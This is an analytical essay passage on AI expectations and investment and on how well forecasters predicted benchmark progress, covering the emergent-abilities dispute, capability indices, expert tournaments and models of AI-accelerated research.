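Anyone who took the mood of August 2024 as a sign that use would fall was wrong. Gartner's claim is harder to judge because it concerned expectations, and people can use a product more while expecting less of it. A company might buy an AI service hoping to cut its costs by 30 per cent and cut them by only 5. It would be disappointed, but if the savings more than covered the subscription, it would renew and might buy accounts for another department. Something like this may be happening widely. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their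 use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent.

Investors' expectations seem to have moved the other way. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. If buyers have grown more sober and investors more excited, then generative AI is past its peak in buyers' expectations but still approaching it in investors', and whether Gartner's announcement was true depends on which group's expectations are measured.

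Those investors could lose money even if revenue grows. At $1.4 trillion, OpenAI would be worth 20 times the annual revenue that Axios reported. If that revenue doubled to $140 billion in a year, but investors who had hoped for more would then pay only eight times revenue, the company would be worth $1.12 trillion, a fifth less than before.

Something similar happened to the internet on a larger scale. New Statesman (2024) dates the dot-com crash from 10 March 2000 and notes that hardly anyone recognised it at the time. A week later the New York Times reported that technology shares were bouncing back. By October 2002 those shares had lost almost 80 per cent of their value, while the proportion of American adults who used the internet had risen from about half to about six in ten. Someone who correctly forecast in early 2000 that the internet would keep spreading could still have lost most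 of their savings by buying technology shares.

The New Statesman suggested that people might remember 24 July 2024, when American technology shares fell sharply, as the day an AI crash began. No crash began then, though one may still come. Two years later Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier (Fortune, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*). Most of that money came from companies building data centres for demand they expect, so the revenue is a better measure of their confidence than of AI use.

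## Whether recent progress in AI was foreseen

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that they give to one system after another. The scores are dated, and forecasters have published many predictions of them since 2021. This makes AI an unusually good case for checking whether progress that looked sudden really was, and whom it surprised.

### Chess and image recognition

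Chess programs' ratings had been climbing for decades when Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and they kept climbing afterwards. Grace describes the trend as so smooth that a point in 2008, four years ahead of it, stands out. The ratings passed the level of the best human player without changing pace, so anyone following them could have expected a computer champion within a few years of 1997.

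AlexNet, a neural network that labelled photographs, looks more like a jump, though it was less than ten years ahead of the trend. In the annual ImageNet competition in 2012, it mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the images. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every other entry from 2010 to 2012 got at least 25 per cent wrong.

The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by 2.4 points, from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points in 2012. At the earlier pace that would have taken almost four years, so AlexNet was about three years early. This estimate is weak because the trend is based on only two competitions. But three years is a long time in a yearly contest, and most researchers in the field switched to neural networks soon afterwards. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold suits ships and bridges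 better than benchmarks, because few benchmarks stay in use for ten years.

### What forecasters expected in 2021

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each benchmark. Their forecasts for 30 June 2022 turned out as follows:

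| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (labelling images altered to mislead the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent intervals. They had not expected a score above 50 per cent on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold, because the best score in 2021 was 6.9 per cent.

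Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt also hired Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who had no such limit. A score of 50.3 per cent was already near the 75th percentile of their forecast for MATH in 2026.

The size of the surprise was also partly due to chance, because Google published the MATH result on the day the question closed. The record until then was about 7 per cent, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have looked slightly too optimistic. When a record rises in jumps, how accurate a forecast looks can depend on the deadline.

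Some forecasters adjusted quickly. Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023, and the results were at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. But Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for a second time.

At least one person foresaw much of the recent progress in AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits it with predicting that programs trained to continue text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while working on a problem, then act as agents. The essay's estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was also close. Nardo thinks such forecasters succeeded by taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction.

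The essay's predictions about politics and culture mostly failed, which fits the older finding that people predict technologies better than their effects. The essay, like Licklider's predictions of computer networks, is famous because it was right, but it shows that AI assistants were not a black swan for everybody.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its average error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it. Its score on a particular task may improve less smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On exam questions like those in MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 arithmetic operations did no better than guessing,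 while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. If the paper was right, developers would often find out what a model could do only after training it.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the way people scored the tests. In one large collection of tasks, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which gave no credit for an answer that was nearly right. To see why this matters, suppose a problem takes n steps, all of them must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others:

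chance of full success = p^n

| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

In a ten-step task, raising the accuracy of each step from 80 to 95 per cent adds only 1.5 correct steps on average, but it raises the chance of getting every step right from 11 to 60 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave models partial credit for arithmetic, based on how far each answer was from the right one, the models' improvement became gradual rather than sudden.

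Small tests can also make a weak ability look absent. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving each problem has about a 90 per cent chance of solving none out of 100, so a researcher will probably record a score of zero and may conclude that the model has no ability.

"Mirage" is too strong a word for the jump in full success. Someone who needs a correct invoice has no use for one with eight digits right out of ten, so the rule without partial credit may be the one that measures usefulness. What the argument does undermine is the claim that nobody could have seen the jump coming. A forecaster who knew the accuracy of each step, and how fast it was rising, could have calculated roughly when full success would take off. (Real models make related mistakes and sometimes correct themselves, so the calculation would not be exact.)

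Later research partly supports both sides. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting text falls below a certain threshold, even when scoring gives partial credit, so scoring doesn't explain every jump. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that training a small model further on a particular task makes the ability appear earlier. By measuring how much earlier, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. That gives a developer some warning, but a new generation of models may use far more than four times the computing power of the last.

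### A steady index and sudden tests

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch put the recent rate at 14 points a year.

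Scores on some individual tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI score in the spring of 2026 was 0.5 per cent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in early September, less than six months after the test's release. That result used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. With another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day.

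The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are for different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and no model could score on a faulty problem, the original 5 per cent would equal about 9 per cent of the sound problems, and the rise would still be very large.

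A steady index is compatible with sudden changes in single tests because a test only distinguishes systems whose ability is close to its own difficulty. Epoch's index relies on an S-shaped relation of this kind:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

Here k is how steeply the score rises. Suppose ability rises by 15 points a year, k is 0.4, and three invented tests have difficulties of 140, 150 and 160.

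| Months | Ability | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 145 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| 8 | 150 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 12 | 155 | 100% | 88% | 12% |
| 16 | 160 | 100% | 98% | 50% |
| 20 | 165 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Ability improves at a constant rate, yet the score on the middle test rises from 12 to 88 per cent in eight months. Someone who watched only the hard test would see no progress for four months and very little for the next four, and might then call what followed a breakthrough.

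With the same steepness, a rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent would take about 13 months. The rise on FrontierMath took about 14 months, so steady general progress could account for all of it. On these assumptions, the rise on ARC-AGI-3 would take nearly a year, but it took less than six months. Either scores on that test rise about twice as steeply with ability, or models improved unusually fast at the particular skills it requires. Companies may well have worked on those skills once the test was public.

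The index's steadiness is a real finding, because the formula does not guarantee it. The index would have jumped if one new method had raised the scores on most tests at once. Grace suggests that jumpy narrow trends may average out in a broad one, so the top speed of Volkswagens, for example, would be jumpier than the top speed of all cars.

Even the 2024 acceleration is small by AI Impacts' method. If the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, then by September 2026 it was a little over two years ahead of the old trend, far short of the method's ten-year threshold.

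The index is less helpful for predicting scores on a new test, because nobody knows the test's difficulty until some model begins to score on it. On the invented scale, a model with an ability of 140 scores essentially zero on a test with a difficulty of 160 and also on one of 200. If ability rises 15 points a year, models will reach the halfway mark on the first test in a little over a year and on the second in four years.

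### Experts' forecasts and the results

The largest comparison of forecasts with outcomes comes from a tournament held in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

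| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious about AI, but not about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. General advice to be bolder would have improved their AI forecasts but made these two worse.

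Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow changes and unlikely events. The result still reflects poorly on human judgement, and it is consistent with the record of older technology forecasts.

The institute now surveys a standing panel every month. At the end of 2025 it asked the panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

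The benchmark's problems change over time, and that comparison used a set of only 15, so 14 per cent means about two correct answers and 33 per cent means five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved just one problem, but had solved three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI could already solve. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a score of 53 per cent by the end of 2025. The institute's figure is lower, possibly because the two come from different sets of problems. Both are well above the experts' forecast, though neither precisely measures how wrong the experts were.

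In April and May 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The forecasters knew that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

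Some forecasters were closer. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. Most of them found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
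| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were nearly right on two tests and too cautious on two others. Their one overestimate, for SWE-bench Verified, may partly reflect faults in the test. OpenAI later audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those 138 would reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, so a system that had not seen the expected answers could hardly have scored much above 84 per cent. The forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and expected the public to worry about AI more than it did.

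The boldest well-known forecast instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that the quantities it had predicted were changing at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. Todd similarly finds that what the heads of AI companies expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

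Todd scored his own predictions as well. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94 per cent by September. One of his explanations is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he chose a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable, because a single year of data is weak evidence of a lasting change.

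Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven. Todd cautions that mathematicians have yet to validate it, which could take years, but adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems. He himself had given only a 7 per cent chance of a major result by the end of 2027. If the solution proves correct, it will be a black swan for most of the people best placed to expect it, even though the general index stayed close to its trend.

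A forecaster can also get the trend right and the destination wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can. She extrapolated the growth in computing power and guessed how much AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain:

years to wait = log(amount needed ÷ amount available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

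Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Ajeya Cotra with foreseeing that more computing power would drive progress, but considers her central date for AGI, in the 2050s, no longer plausible. Such dates are sensitive to the assumed growth in computing power. If AGI needs a trillion times the computing power available, the wait is about 25 years if that power triples every year, and 12 years if it grows tenfold.

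### Whether AI will speed up AI research

Even forecasters who follow the trend closely could miss a future jump if AI begins to accelerate its own development. Better systems would do more of the research, which would speed up the development of still better systems. When the economist Tom Davidson added this possibility to Cotra's model in 2023, the median date for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043.

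Whether the process accelerates depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose AI's research ability doubles in 12 months, each doubling makes later research twice as fast, and each doubling takes m times as much work as the one before. The second doubling then takes 12 × m ÷ 2 months.

- If m is 1.5, successive doublings take 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months, and any number of them would fit into four years.
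- If m is 2, every doubling takes 12 months.
- If m is 3, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

Nothing can double without limit, so the first case means very fast progress until something else runs out, such as electricity or chips.

Sceptics of acceleration point to evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the productivity of research, across many fields, halves about every 13 years. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence against acceleration than it seems, because chips went through roughly 20 doublings in that time, so each took only about 15 per cent more researchers than the last. In the simple model that would be an m of 1.15, well below the threshold of 2. The comparison is loose, because nobody has shown that doubling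 an AI system's ability would double the speed of research.

A better objection is that AI may speed up only some of the work. If it does a share a of the research s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall gain is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a ÷ s)

If AI did half of the work of research 100 times as fast as people, research would go only about twice as fast. If it did 90 per cent, research would go about nine times as fast, and at 99 per cent about 50 times. Human decisions and experiments that need weeks on scarce chips could therefore hold back progress for a long time. Epoch AI also warns that RE-Bench's research tasks are much tidier than real research, which involves huge codebases and many jobs at once, so a high score doesn't mean AI could take over the whole process.

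If the last human tasks are the bottleneck, automating the last tenth of the work matters far more than automating the first half, which changes little. Aeroplanes likewise had no effect on the Atlantic speed record until they could fly far enough to cross, and then they raised it suddenly. An index that rises steadily by 14 or 15 points a year is therefore evidence that no jump has happened yet, but only weak evidence that none is coming. Tracking the share of research that still depends on people would be more useful.

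Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the feedback to matter, but later than in their scenario. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the change from fully automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. They also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, which would make these dates later unless automation compensated.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about this kind of acceleration (METR 2025). Respondents were given several hypothetical situations and asked what would follow from each. METR did the survey because people who accept the same test results still disagree about what those results imply.

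### Technical facts and views of history

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that such disagreements are mainly philosophical. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. In their view, the camps disagree about whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate. Each side has to assume answers that science cannot prove.

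On the third question, they compare how fast innovations and bottlenecks grow. Progress accelerates if innovations grow faster, stays steady if both grow at the same rate, and stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster. These cases correspond to the three values of m.

Both those who expect progress to keep accelerating and those who expect it to level off have confidently extrapolated from history. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal production to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but he argues that new ones take over and keep the total growing exponentially. His critic Theodore Modis thinks that the total will level off too. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent of the population,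 but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so it is often impossible to tell from past data which one progress is following.

The scored forecasts give Fisher and Severini some support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100. In Epoch's survey, those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. If the long-term dispute were mostly about technical facts, one side should by now have predicted them noticeably better.

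But some of the disagreement is technical, and evidence has begun to settle it. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that systems trained on human behaviour are unlikely to do better than humans. AI has solved problems that no mathematician had solved, which is strong evidence against his argument, at least in mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer. People could also measure the value of m and the share of research that AI can do, although nobody has measured them well.

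Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in AI's future can help bring it about. A government or company has strong reason to spend more on building AGI if it thinks that AGI is inevitable and that whoever builds it first will gain an enormous advantage. Similarly, chip makers adopted the doublings predicted by Moore's law as targets for their own research.
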